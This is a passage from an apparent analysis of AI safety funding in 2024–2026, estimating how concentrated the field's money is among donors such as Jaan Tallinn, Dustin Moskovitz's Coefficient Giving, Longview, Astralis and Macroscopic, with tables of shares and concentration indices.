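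Some of the money also depended on other donors. In a matching pledge, Tallinn promises to match outside gifts to an organisation up to a set amount, at a rate such as two to one. These pledges made up $9.4m of the 2025 recommendations, or 27%, including all $1.6m for MIRI. Without outside gifts, Tallinn would have owed only $24.9m. The pledges gave grantees a reason to find other supporters when, in Tallinn's words, SFF's money was becoming "ridiculously contested".

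Tallinn's share fell sharply in 2025 by any of these counts. By Manifund's figures, SFF supplied 6% of that year's $566m, or 5% counting only its $29.4m for AI. SFF's and Open Philanthropy's own figures work out to 24 cents from SFF for every dollar from Open Philanthropy in 2024, and 10 cents in 2025.

Part of this fall may come from missing data. SFF's grant round grew in 2025, and its total fell only because its list shows $16.6m of Initiative Committee grants in 2024 and none in 2025. SFF warns that the list may omit recent grants. Even if the committee gave another $16.6m in 2025, Tallinn's share would have been only about 9%. Open Philanthropy's giving had more than doubled, and no plausible gap in SFF's records is large enough to offset that increase.

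### Moskovitz's money in SFF's 2026 round

SFF expected its main 2026 round to distribute $14m to $28m. On 30 September it announced recommendations of $64.6m, which it later reduced to $63.1m. Tallinn's share of the reduced total, $34.10m, is almost the same as the $34.33m he funded in 2025, so Moskovitz's $29.03m accounts for all of the round's growth.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list of grants shows that donors other than Tallinn had contributed before 2026, although Manifund describes that year's round as the first for more than one funder. Jed McCaleb and the Casey and Family Foundation paid for $0.75m of grants in the second half of 2021, and FLI paid for $1.5m in the second half of 2023. FLI and Borgeson also supported the flexHEG round. In 2026, a second donor paid almost half of the total for the first time.

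The list names Tallinn as a donor for all 115 grants. He is the only donor for 45 of them, worth $15.0m, including $2.2m for METR, which tests what AI models can do. He and Moskovitz share the other 70, worth $48.1m. Moskovitz is due to pay $29.0m of that, or 60%, which means many organisations with SFF grants will get most of that money from him.

For example, after Coefficient Giving renewed its support for Epoch AI with $68m, SFF recommended another $646,000. Moskovitz, who also funds Coefficient Giving, is to pay $542,000 (84%) of the SFF amount, so only Tallinn's $104,000 is new money from a different donor.

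Splitting the round between Tallinn and Moskovitz lowers SFF's HHI from 10,000 to about 5,000. This makes SFF less dependent on Tallinn, but it makes the field more dependent on Moskovitz, because his contribution comes on top of what he already gives through Coefficient Giving.

SFF's Recommenders evaluated the applications, so Coefficient Giving's staff did not necessarily choose the grants, and some Recommenders may have had different priorities from Coefficient Giving. SFF had expected to distribute only $2m to $4m through the Freedom Track, but $31.2m, half of the money, came through it. Moskovitz's use of SFF therefore probably spread decisions about his money among more people, even though it increased his share of the funding.

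The final payments could still be lower, because $9.0m of Tallinn's $34.1m is in matching pledges that depend on other donors. SFF also withdrew one recommendation three days after the announcement, by which time it had already paid an earlier speculation grant to the same recipient. However, Tallinn has also promised at least $5m for a prize to encourage AI companies to inspect one another's security, and up to $5m more if other funders contribute. SFF has yet to announce three smaller rounds, but they are for climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement, so they should have little effect on AI safety funding.

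### Lightcone Commons

Tallinn and Moskovitz also both support Lightcone Commons, a grantmaking platform that Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure announced in July 2026. Its process is similar to SFF's but aims to take less of applicants' and evaluators' time. Applications for the first round closed on 23 August, and recommendations were due by about 23 October (*Introducing Lightcone Commons*, 2026).

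According to Manifund, the platform had not published a list of grants or a final total by 1 November. The funders seem to have decided the round, since Manifold Markets said that day that they had agreed to give Manifold $275,000. Lightcone Commons expected to grant about $45m overall, up from the $15m to $25m planned at launch.

The available list of contributions is from the launch. Tallinn offered $10m if other funders together gave the same amount, and Moskovitz offered about $5m. Two anonymous donors offered at least $5m between them, the LTFF and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund about $2m each, and two individuals about $0.3m in total. These amounts add up to $24.3m, so the source of the other $20.7m of the $45m is unknown. At launch, Tallinn's share was 41% and Moskovitz's 21%. If neither has increased his contribution, their shares of the $45m are 22% and 11%. If Moskovitz supplied all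 of the extra money, his share is 57%.

The next table shows the 2026 shares when SFF and Lightcone Commons are divided between their donors. Manifund's expected totals for 13 funders come to about $1.85bn. Of this, $1bn is Coefficient Giving's planned spending on all catastrophic risks, so the largest donor's share is probably too high in every row. The calculations assume that the $1bn excludes Moskovitz's gifts to the two funds.

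| Treatment of the two funds in 2026 | Moskovitz and Tuna ($m) | Share | Tallinn ($m) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each fund is a separate donor, with SFF credited to Tallinn | 1,000 | 54.0% | 63.1 | 3.4% |
| SFF divided between its two donors | 1,029 | 55.6% | 34.1 | 1.8% |
| Lightcone Commons also divided, with contributions as at launch | 1,034 | 55.9% | 44.1 | 2.4% |
| The same, with all launch contributions scaled up to $45m | 1,038 | 56.1% | 52.6 | 2.8% |
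| The same, with Moskovitz supplying all the extra money | 1,055 | 57.0% | 44.1 | 2.4% |

Assigning the money correctly nearly halves Tallinn's share in the second row but raises Moskovitz and Tuna's by less than two percentage points. Even under the least favourable assumption about Lightcone Commons, their share rises by only three points. Coefficient Giving's own budget is so large that the money it doesn't control barely changes its donors' share.

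The correction matters more to small organisations looking for funding. Six of Manifund's 13 funders accept general applications, and they expected to give about $141m in 2026. If this money is counted by fund, SFF supplies 45% and Moskovitz appears to supply none. If the donors to SFF and Lightcone Commons are counted separately, with the launch contributions, Tallinn supplies 31% and Moskovitz 24%. Moskovitz's share is actually higher, because one of the six, BlueDot Impact, also receives grants from Coefficient Giving. An organisation that Coefficient Giving has turned down can still apply to these funders, but about a quarter of the money they offer also comes from Moskovitz.

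### When Tallinn's giving made a difference

The table shows the largest donor's share with and without Tallinn's money, which is one way to judge his effect on concentration. The shares are calculated from McAleese's figures for 2022 to 2024 and Manifund's for 2025 and 2026, and the 2026 row uses the launch contributions to Lightcone Commons. The comparison assumes that other donors would have given the same amounts without him.

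| Year | Tallinn's giving counted ($m) | Largest donor's share | Share without Tallinn's money | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 63% | 68% | 4 |
| 2023 | 30 | 57% | 91% | 34 |
| 2024 | 13.2 | 72% | 85% | 13 |
| 2025 | 35 | 72% | 77% | 5 |
| 2026 | 44.1 | 56% | 57% | 1 |

Tallinn's giving lowered the largest donor's share most in 2023. If SFF's AI safety grants had stayed at $7m that year, Open Philanthropy would have supplied 80% of the three funds' money, since the Future Fund no longer existed. The 34-point difference from the actual share is too large because the count includes only three funds. Adding rough amounts for Longview and FLI reduces it to 22 points, still the largest effect in these years except perhaps for 2024.

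Tallinn probably also lowered Open Philanthropy's share noticeably in 2021, when SFF's grants rose from $5.4m to $19.4m. Open Philanthropy's total for that year is unknown. If it gave $73m, as it did in 2022, Tallinn's $22m would have lowered its share by about 15 percentage points, assuming all of his money went to AI safety and the only other gifts were the cryptocurrency donations to MIRI.

In 2024 Tallinn roughly kept pace. Using the fuller figure of $26.1m for that year increases the difference from 13 to 22 points, the same as in 2023 with Longview and FLI included. His giving stayed high and steady while Open Philanthropy's grew, so he slowed the rise in Open Philanthropy's share but didn't prevent it.

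After that, Tallinn's giving no longer kept up with the field. He gave almost the same amount through SFF's main round in 2025 and 2026, while Coefficient Giving and several newer donors expanded. The largest donor's share may well be lower in 2026 than in 2025, but Tallinn accounts for little of any drop. To lower the share by 13 points again, as in the 2024 row, he would have to give more than $500m in 2026, over twice what SFF has distributed from all donors since 2019.

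## Donors who entered or grew after 2023

In October 2023, nearly a year after FTX collapsed, Skoglund and Jona reported Longview Philanthropy's very rough estimate that it knew of $20m to $100m in additional AI safety donations for 2024. They also cited a prediction market that gave a 45% chance of a new donor giving at least $50m to existential risk or other longtermist work by the end of 2024. No published figure shows a single new AI safety donor giving that much in 2024. Several smaller sources together gave roughly $41m to AI safety in 2024 and $105m in 2025.

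The table lists these sources and some that contributed less than expected. The 2026 amounts are plans or estimates unless marked otherwise, and most of the 2024 amounts are estimates.

| Funder | Whose money | First known AI safety giving | 2024 ($m) | 2025 ($m) | 2026 ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | Its clients | By 2023 | 24 | 60 | 200 |
| Astralis Foundation | Well over a dozen donors | About 2024 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
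| AISTOF | Several donors | 2023 | Up to 7 | 15 | 25–40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 2023 | Unknown | 10 | 20 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Jan Beckers | 2023 | Unknown | Unknown | 10 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Its own assets | 2021 | Up to 30 | 30–40 | Up to 100 |
| Navigation Fund | Jed McCaleb | 2021, through SFF | None confirmed | None confirmed | None confirmed |
| Founders Pledge | Entrepreneurs | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Over 1 (paid by June) |

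### Donors new to the field

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and his wife Wendy fund Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that supports academic research. In February 2025 it announced a $10m AI safety programme with 27 projects. This is the most certain figure for any of the new donors, because the foundation published both the total and the number of projects. Manifund estimates $20m for 2026, but Schmidt Sciences has given no total for the 21 projects it added early that year. By 1 November it had announced no awards from three later calls for proposals. It shares one of those calls, worth up to $10m, with Google DeepMind and three other funders.

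The Astralis Foundation, a British non-profit with a Swedish sister organisation, pools donors' money to support work in Europe and Asia, including China. It accepts nothing from major AI companies, their employees or governments. According to an August 2026 job notice cited by Manifund, Astralis had "mobilized" more than $60m that year and planned to reach about $100m by December. This may include money that donors have promised but Astralis has not yet granted, because the notice lists $100m in grants as a goal for 2027. Astralis also reported giving more than $30m to over 15 grantees in its first 18 months. If that period ended in December 2025 and Astralis gave the money at an even rate, it gave about $10m in 2024 and $20m in 2025.

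JueYan Zhang, a former BlackRock portfolio manager, started AISTOF in 2023 to fill urgent gaps quickly. The fund has made more than 150 grants, but its totals are mostly guesswork. Manifund's Trace database lists $15m for 2025, $25m for 2026 and $47m overall, which leaves $7m for 2023 and 2024 together. Only $1.75m of the 2025 amount appears as grants on AISTOF's Manifund account. Manifund's funder table instead lists $40m for 2026, citing private communications. AISTOF says it has raised more than $30m, so either that figure is out of date or the $47m is too high.

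In September 2026, the German technology investor Jan Beckers committed €50m over three to seven years through the GTR AI Safety Fund, or about €7m to €17m a year. Since 2023, his foundation has supported groups such as Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, but the foundation publishes no yearly totals. Beckers also appears on Astralis's website, so some of his money might be counted in both funds' figures.

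Some large American philanthropists entered the field without setting up an AI safety fund. In 2024, The Audacious Project, a group of donors that includes the Gates Foundation and MacKenzie Scott, supported METR. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the group supports a new set of projects each year, and most of the 2024 projects were unrelated to AI. The totals below leave out this grant, so they understate how much new donors gave in 2024.

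### The $20m a year that did not arrive

Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, seemed likely to become one of the field's largest donors. EA Forum's *The Navigation Fund* dates his foundation to November 2023 and cites an announcement that it was hiring someone to distribute $20m a year for AI safety. Manifund reports that this giving seems not to have happened and that the figure is no longer on the foundation's website.

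McCaleb had ample money. Grantable's *Navigation Charitable Fund*, a summary of US tax filings, shows assets of about $1.3bn and nine grants totalling $35.1m in 2024. This appears to be McCaleb's foundation, given its name and the $1.3bn it received in 2023, although the filings may cover a related body. If the assets are his, $20m a year would have been less than 2% of them.

In a memo for Giving What We Can, a non-profit that promotes effective giving, Moore and Hoeijmakers (2025) described the Navigation Fund as a major new funder that gave $10m to $100m a year. That range covers all causes, including animal welfare, so counting it all as AI safety funding would wrongly make the fund look like a large donor to the field.

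### Longview, Founders Pledge and their clients

Longview has advised major donors since 2018. It recommends grants that its clients usually pay directly, and it runs several funds. By October 2023 it had moved more than $55m in total, including over $10m expected for that year. Longview Philanthropy's *AI Grantmaker (Generalist or US AI Policy)* (2025), a job notice from mid-2025, put the total at more than $120m.

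Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF* (2025) reported that Longview had directed over $50m in 2025 by 19 November. A staff member put the total at over $60m shortly afterwards, and a job notice in August 2026 put it at over $75m. These are probably successive counts for the same year, since the first two were published before it ended. All three include money for work on nuclear weapons as well as AI.

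Manifund uses $60m as its AI safety figure. This is plausible if about a fifth of the $75m went to other risks. But at the start of 2026, four of Longview's ten grantmakers worked on nuclear risks. If the money was split in the same proportion as the staff, AI safety received $45m.

The 2024 amount is harder to establish because the sources conflict. Moore and Hoeijmakers put it at over $50m in one part of their memo and over $30m in another, while Longview's staff member said $60m was more than twice the 2024 total, which implies less than $30m. The lower figures fit Longview's lifetime totals better. Those totals grew by about $65m between October 2023 and June 2025, so if $50m of this came in 2024, only $15m would remain for the other eight months, when Longview's giving was rising quickly. If Longview directed about $30m in 2024 and four-fifths of it went to AI, the AI amount was about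 $24m.

The $200m target for 2026 comes from hiring materials that Longview has since removed. In a later notice, Longview said only that the year would be "substantially bigger" than 2025. The jump in the running total on Longview's website in the first half of 2026 is some support for the target, but part of the increase may be money from earlier years. The total started the year at $89m, well below the $120m Longview had already reported in its job notice, so the website must have used a narrower or incomplete count at first.

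Longview's private Frontier AI Fund, for donors giving more than $100,000, accounts for a small part of these amounts. It opened in late 2024 and had raised $8.6m by early 2025 and about $9m by the middle of that year. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* reports that the fund supported 18 organisations in its first nine months. Even if it had spent everything by then, at least four-fifths of the $60m must have come through other funds or directly from clients.

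Founders Pledge, whose members are entrepreneurs, also advises many donors, but most of their money goes to causes other than AI safety. Founders Pledge (2025) reports that members gave $143m to its recommendations in 2024, 69% more than the year before. The only AI amount it reports separately is just over $1m, which its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund directed to work on the risks of advanced AI in the first six months of 2026, according to Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026). Members may have given more to AI safety directly, but there is no total for such gifts.

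### Macroscopic's longer history

The Swiss non-profit Macroscopic Ventures started in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research and later became Polaris Ventures, before taking its current name. EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures* describes 2021 commitments of $15m to the Cooperative AI Foundation and $3m to a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University. Macroscopic's assets were about $200m in July 2022. Manifund names Macroscopic's four founders but does not give the source of the money.

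Macroscopic gave around $30m in 2025, according to EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*, which also lists early investments in Anthropic. In a comment on Moore and Hoeijmakers' memo, a Macroscopic representative expected the 2025 total to be closer to $40m. The memo puts Macroscopic's 2024 giving above $30m, but that figure may belong to 2025. The memo's first version seems to have left Macroscopic out, and a reader then pointed to the $30m on Macroscopic's website, which was the plan for 2025.

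Another part of the memo suggests that $30m is too high for 2024. Moore and Hoeijmakers estimate that donors and funds other than Open Philanthropy and GiveWell moved about $300m, of which about 30%, or $90m, went to global catastrophic risks. Subtracting SFF's $41m and the LTFF's $4m leaves about $45m for everyone else, including money for biosecurity and nuclear risks. If Longview gave AI safety $24m and Macroscopic gave it $30m, their combined $54m would exceed that amount.

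Macroscopic Ventures plans to make up to $100m in grants and investments in 2026. Its interests include AI governance, animal welfare, political extremism and the welfare of AI systems. It doesn't publish a plan for each area, so AI safety could receive at most $100m and will probably receive less.

### New funds with existing donors' money

Several funds have appeared since 2023 without bringing in many new donors. Lightcone Commons depends partly on Tallinn and Moskovitz. BlueDot Impact, which gave about $9.1m in small grants in the first ten months of 2026, received $25.6m over three years from Coefficient Giving. In September 2026 Coefficient also transferred its programme for people changing careers to BlueDot, with a grant to support it, so money for applicants can still come from Moskovitz and Tuna, Coefficient's main funders.

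The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) closed in August 2026. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, began with about $0.9m of the LTFF's remaining money, and most of the other $2.8m was due to be distributed through Lightcone Commons. Adding up totals by fund could count this money twice, once under the LTFF and again under the fund that received it.

### Company and government money

OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants paid about $9.9m in 2024, nearly all of a $10m programme. The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund has spent its money more slowly, paying $3m in 2024 by McAleese's count. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports more than $5m for 11 recipients in December 2025. The Forum has announced no grants since and appears to be winding the fund down.

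The AI Safety Fund combines company and philanthropic money. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as backers, along with Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and two other foundations. The Forum doesn't say how much each gave, so the philanthropic part can't be added to the donors' totals.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs the Alignment Project, which has more than £27m for research on making AI systems act as intended. Its named backers include AISTOF, Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. There are no separate amounts for each backer. Adding the £27m to AISTOF's and Schmidt Sciences' totals would count some money twice.

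### How much the newer donors lowered the largest share

The next table combines Longview's clients, Astralis, AISTOF and Schmidt Sciences, and shows Macroscopic separately. It uses Open Philanthropy's own totals for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, and excludes company and government programmes. Manifund's total excludes the $1.75m that AISTOF gave through it in 2025. All shares are calculated from these totals.

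| Donor or group | 2024 ($m) | 2025 ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 168 | 351 |
| Tallinn, through SFF | 39.2 | 35 |
| FLI, LTFF, Manifund and others | 11.5 | 12.4 |
| Longview's clients | 24 | 60 |
| Astralis | 10 | 20 |
| AISTOF | 7 | 15 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 0 | 10 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 289.7 | 533.4 |
| Open Philanthropy's share | 58% | 66% |
| Its share without the newer donors | 68% | 82% |
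| Its share without them or Macroscopic | 77% | 88% |

The four newer sources lowered Open Philanthropy's share by about 10 percentage points in 2024 and 16 in 2025, assuming other donors would have given the same amounts without them. Not all of the money was new, since Longview's clients had already given more than $10m across all causes in 2023.

The newer donors more than doubled their giving from 2024 to 2025, adding $64m, but Open Philanthropy's share still rose because it added $183m. How much its share rose is uncertain because Macroscopic's 2024 amount is so doubtful. If Macroscopic gave nothing to AI safety that year, Open Philanthropy's 2024 share was 65%, almost the same as in 2025.

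Other uncertainties affect the 2025 result less. Open Philanthropy's share would be 68% if Longview's AI funding was $45m and 64% if it was $75m. If McCaleb had given the promised $20m, Open Philanthropy's share would have been 63%. The share calculated from Manifund's table is higher, at 72%, mainly because Manifund credits Coefficient Giving with $409m and has no 2025 amount for Astralis.

### Counting an adviser as one donor

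The table counts Longview's clients as one donor. Longview doesn't publish how many clients it has or how much each gives, so the calculation below assumes that 20 clients each gave $3m in 2025.

| Measure for 2025 | Longview as one donor | Longview as 20 equal donors |
|---|---|---|
| Largest-donor share | 66% | 66% |
| Two-donor share | 77% | 72% |
| HHI | 4,560 | 4,440 |
| HHI without Open Philanthropy | 1,960 | 930 |

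Splitting Longview barely changes the HHI for the whole field, which still mostly reflects Open Philanthropy's share. It has a much larger effect among the remaining donors, whose money is as concentrated as if it came from five equal donors in the first column and about eleven in the second. The real figure probably lies between the two, since clients' gifts are unlikely to be equal. A single client who gave more than $35m would be the second-largest donor, ahead of Tallinn.

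Longview also has thousands of small donors, but they have almost no effect on these measures. Its public Emerging Challenges Fund received $1.5m from 2,171 people in 2025, an average of about $690 each. Longview is closing the fund.

Twenty clients of one adviser give a grantee fewer independent chances of funding than twenty separate donors would, because many of them see the same recommendations. A group that Longview turns down may lose its chance with most of its clients. Longview also depends partly on the field's largest donor, Open Philanthropy, which gave it $15,961,273 in general support in October 2024. That is more than half of what Longview directed to all causes that year. The grant presumably pays for staff and other costs over several years, so the clients' gifts are still their own money, but it helps explain how Longview could reach more donors.

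### Open Philanthropy's case for more funders

In October 2025, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) asked other donors to help fund the field, partly because Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, declined some grants that Open Philanthropy's staff thought were outstanding. For example, some conservative groups working on AI policy might not be a good fit for Good Ventures. These groups also benefit from having recognisably conservative donors, and groups working on European policy benefit from having European donors.

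Because many grantees limit how much they accept from any one source, outside money can also release more from Good Ventures. If a grantee limits Good Ventures to a fraction *c* of its income, and other donors give *x*, the most that Good Ventures can give is:

*x* × *c* / (1 − *c*)

With a limit of 50%, each outside dollar lets Good Ventures give another dollar. With a limit of 40%, each lets it give 67 cents. Coefficient Giving calls this an implicit match of about one to one. It has occasionally offered formal matches at the same rate, and it invites donors who give at least $250,000 a year to ask about them. The implicit match works only if the grantee has reached its limit, can use more money and has a project that Good Ventures wants to support.

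Coefficient Giving says it can usually recommend grants to outside donors that are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants, meaning those it would make with a little more money. Matching could account for part of this. Suppose that a marginal grant produces one unit of benefit per dollar and a grant to the new organisation produces *v* units. An outside dollar then produces *v* units directly. It also moves a Good Ventures dollar from a use worth one unit to a use worth *v*, so the total gain is:

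*v* + (*v* − 1) = 2*v* − 1

With the match, the outside donor therefore achieves twice the benefit of the marginal grant if the new organisation is 1.5 times as cost-effective as that grant, and five times the benefit if it is three times as cost-effective. Without the match, the organisation would have to be two to five times as cost-effective. Coefficient Giving doesn't explain how it arrived at its range, and the estimate covers opportunities its staff selected, so it is weak evidence of what an average new donor would achieve.

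Matching also means that outside money reduces concentration less. In 2025, another $50m from outside donors would have lowered Open Philanthropy's share from 66% to 60%. If Good Ventures had matched it in full with additional money, the share would have fallen only to 63%. A grantee's dependence on Good Ventures might therefore fall much more than the field's as a whole.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has tried to attract other donors in a similar way. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains that applicants who accepted a matching pledge received better evaluations because the software counted the benefit of the outside money they would have to raise. One of the programme's stated aims was to diversify funding sources.

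### Whether donors responded

Most of the growth in 2025 can't have been a response to the October appeal, because Schmidt Sciences announced its programme in February and Longview had been advising donors for years. Longview had also made much the same case months before the appeal. Its service for donors giving more than $100,000 offered grants that the largest donors were unlikely to fund fully, or that needed money from a particular country or industry. Longview held an event for finance professionals in December 2024 and another for employees of a technology company in February 2025.

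Open Philanthropy also advised more than 20 donors before the article appeared. Their gifts may have resulted partly from its earlier efforts, but without a list of the gifts or their amounts, that effect can't be separated from the effect of growing public interest in AI.

The research organisation FAR.AI has diversified its funding, but a list of its funders may exaggerate how much. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF and CSET among the main supporters behind FAR.AI's 2025 commitments, but doesn't say how much each contributed. Open Philanthropy paid to launch CSET, so some of CSET's support for FAR.AI may also have come from Moskovitz and Tuna.

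The plans for 2026 are better, though still weak, evidence that donors responded to Coefficient Giving's appeal. Astralis and Beckers offer the kind of European funding that Coefficient Giving had said was missing, and both support European policy groups or researchers. However, Astralis had started before the appeal, and neither donor has publicly attributed its growth to Coefficient Giving.

Longview's clients, Astralis, AISTOF, Schmidt Sciences, Macroscopic and Beckers are expected to give a combined $470m in 2026, about a quarter of the $1.85bn in Manifund's table. If they give only half of that and the other donors give the expected amount, Coefficient Giving's share would rise from 54% to 62%. By 1 November, Longview's website no longer included its $200m plan, the largest of these.

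## Coefficient Giving's expansion in 2025 and 2026

Open Philanthropy, the largest donor, more than doubled its AI safety commitments in 2025, so the newer donors reduced its share much less than they otherwise would have. If it had committed $168m again that year, its share on the previous section's figures would have been 48%, not 66%. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November, and as of September 2026 it expected to nearly triple its 2025 commitments.

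### What it gave in 2025

Coefficient Giving's published figures for 2025 cover different work. Its grants database lists $324.3m from its main AI fund, the Navigating Transformative AI Fund, and $85.0m from the Global Catastrophic Risks (GCR) Opportunities Fund. Manifund adds the two to get $409m. Coefficient Giving's own total of $351m covers technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that technical safety received $157m of this, up from $46m in 2024.

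Technical safety therefore accounts for $111m of the $183m increase, or 61%. Coefficient said that better AI models had made experimental safety research more practical, so the main limits were now money and skilled people rather than ideas. In early 2025 it published a detailed call for research proposals and simplified how it approved them.

McAleese counted only $63.6m from Open Philanthropy in 2024. If that included all $46m of its technical grants, it included only about $18m of the other $122m. His narrow definition is therefore more likely than missing grants to explain most of the gap.

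It is less clear how much of Coefficient's AI governance grantmaking the $351m includes. *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, a Coefficient Giving job notice from spring 2026, puts the governance team's 2025 grants at more than $140m. The $351m probably includes at least some of this. Otherwise security and fieldbuilding alone would have received $194m, more than twice the total of the GCR Opportunities Fund, whose team includes the head of fieldbuilding. If the $351m includes none of it, Coefficient gave about $491m to AI safety.

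The GCR Opportunities Fund is also hard to classify. Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* says the fund pays for work outside the dedicated AI and biosecurity funds, but lists advanced AI and bioengineering as its main concerns. Only part of the $85.0m should count as AI safety.

The database probably doesn't contain every grant either. It has 189 grants for the main AI fund in 2025, while the CEO's letter mentions more than 200 for technical safety alone.

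### The share in 2025

Manifund lists 2025 amounts for seven other funders: Longview, SFF, Macroscopic, AISTOF, Schmidt Sciences, Manifund itself and the LTFF. Together they gave $157.2m. The shares in the table are calculated from this total and each possible figure for Coefficient.

| Coefficient's giving in 2025 | Amount ($m) | All eight funders ($m) | Coefficient's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main AI fund only | 324.3 | 481.5 | 67% |
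| Its own figure for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | 351 | 508.2 | 69% |
| Both funds, as Manifund counts them | 409 | 566.2 | 72% |
| Its own figure plus $140m for governance, if separate | 491 | 648.2 | 76% |

In the third row, the two-donor share is 83% if Longview counts as one donor, and the HHI is about 5,400, the same concentration as 1.9 donors of equal size.

Manifund leaves 12 funders out of its table but describes them separately:

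| Funder left out | Known AI safety giving |
|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | $7.08m in eight grants in 2025 |
| Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund | More than $5m announced in December 2025 |
| Nvidia, a chip company | Computing worth $250m over five years, promised in October 2026 |
| Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers | $5m, promised in September 2026 |
| AI Forge, a US government programme | University awards of about $1.5m each, open for applications in 2026 |
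| grantmaking.ai, a project housed at Manifund | $1m to 33 projects in 2026 |
| AI Risk Mitigation Fund | About $2m to Lightcone Commons in 2026 |
| Halcyon Futures, which helps start new organisations | No yearly total |
| Foresight, which funds work at its research hubs | Grants typically of $30,000 to $100,000, no total |
| ILIAD, which funds alignment theory | No total |
| Astera, which mainly supports the research group Simplex | No total |
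| Navigation Fund | None confirmed |

Few of these would change Coefficient's 2025 share much, because most of the large amounts date from 2026 or come from companies and governments. Manifund has no 2025 amounts for Astralis or the GTR AI Safety Fund. Adding FLI's $7.1m and the earlier estimate of $20m for Astralis lowers that share from 72% to 69%.

Coefficient's share would fall to 50% only if donors missing from the table had given another $252m, 1.6 times as much as the seven listed funders. But Coefficient's comparison with climate philanthropy implied that other donors gave between $282m and $582m in 2024, far more than any public list shows. If that rough estimate was right, Coefficient may have supplied less than half of the money in 2025 as well.

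### Whether the share rose from 2024

McAleese's figure of 57% for 2024 includes government and company programmes, while Manifund's 72% for 2025 does not. Without those programmes, McAleese's figure for 2024 is also 72%.

The match between the two sources at 72% is partly a coincidence, because their methods differ in ways that affect the share in opposite directions. McAleese classified grants one by one, while Manifund uses the totals of Coefficient's two funds, which makes Coefficient's share look larger. Manifund also includes $115m from Longview, Macroscopic, AISTOF and Schmidt Sciences, which makes Coefficient's share look smaller. McAleese's table has no line for any of these four, although several of them gave money in 2024.

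The next table compares the two years. The fourth row gives Coefficient's and SFF's own figures, which include SFF's grants for other causes. The last row gives the previous section's estimates of the newer donors' giving.

| Comparison | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Published lists as they stand | 57% | 72% |
| Without government and company money | 72% | 72% |
| The same, with only Coefficient's main AI fund in 2025 | 72% | 67% |
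| Only the four funders on both lists (Coefficient, SFF, LTFF and Manifund) | 78% | 89% |
| Coefficient's own figures, with the newer donors in both years | 58% | 66% |

The last row is the best comparison because it uses similar definitions for both years. Coefficient's commitments grew by 109%, while other donors' giving grew by 50%. But if Macroscopic gave nothing to AI safety in 2024, other donors' giving grew by 99% and Coefficient's share rose by only about one point. Coefficient's share probably rose in 2025, but by well under the 15 points that the published lists suggest.

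McAleese and Manifund also differ in how they treat FLI, SFF's grants for other causes, and money passed between funds, but these differences are smaller.

### Redwood Research, Resolution and other large grants

Coefficient's largest grants grew along with its budget. As of September 2026, most of its catastrophic-risk grants of more than $20m were from that year.

Redwood Research received two large awards within a year. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, dates the first to November 2025. The grant was worth $36,566,000, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, and funded research on controlling AI systems and on models that only pretend to accept their training. It equals 11% of the main AI fund's total for 2025.

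In September 2026 Coefficient Giving wrote that its staff had recently recommended more than $70m for Redwood "over the next two years". This is probably separate from the $36.6m grant awarded ten months earlier. The wording would be odd for a grant that old, and the $36.6m appears in grant records while the $70m is missing from the public database. If so, Coefficient committed more than $106m to Redwood in under a year. But the September post didn't mention the earlier grant, so the $70m could include some of that money. Even if it included all $36.6m, Coefficient's share for 2026 would fall by only about one percentage point.

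Resolution received the largest grant, $160m, which was more than the seven other funders in Manifund's table gave in total in 2025. Geoffrey Irving leads this non-profit, which started in June 2026 and studies how to be more confident that AI systems will do what people intend. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) reported the grant in July 2026.

Of Coefficient Giving's $160m grant to Resolution, only $108m is guaranteed. The other $52m depends on how well Resolution recruits and how much computing it needs, according to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The guaranteed part includes a small budget for grants to other researchers, so some of Coefficient's money may later be listed as Resolution's. Coefficient is Resolution's only funder for now, but Resolution plans to seek money from several sources once it has results.

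Coefficient also renewed its support for Epoch AI with $68m over three years, at least 2.7 times as much per year as it gave over the previous four years (own calculation). The awards to Resolution, Redwood and Epoch total about $298m, equal to 85% of what Coefficient committed to its whole AI portfolio in 2025.

Coefficient also made decisions faster. Resolution's grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. Coefficient approved $10m for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman's institute after 12 days. A typical grant now needs approval from the staff member who investigated it and one other person.

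In September 2026 Coefficient began looking for founders of new AI safety organisations through Project Tailwind. Manifund reports that the project offers $200,000 to $2m for the earliest stage and $20m to more than $200m for organisations ready to expand. If Coefficient makes many grants at the upper end, its commitments will vary even more from year to year.

### The plan to give $1bn in 2026

Coefficient's expectations for 2026 changed during the year, and so did the work they covered:

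| Date | Expected giving | Work included |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Perhaps no dramatic increase | AI |
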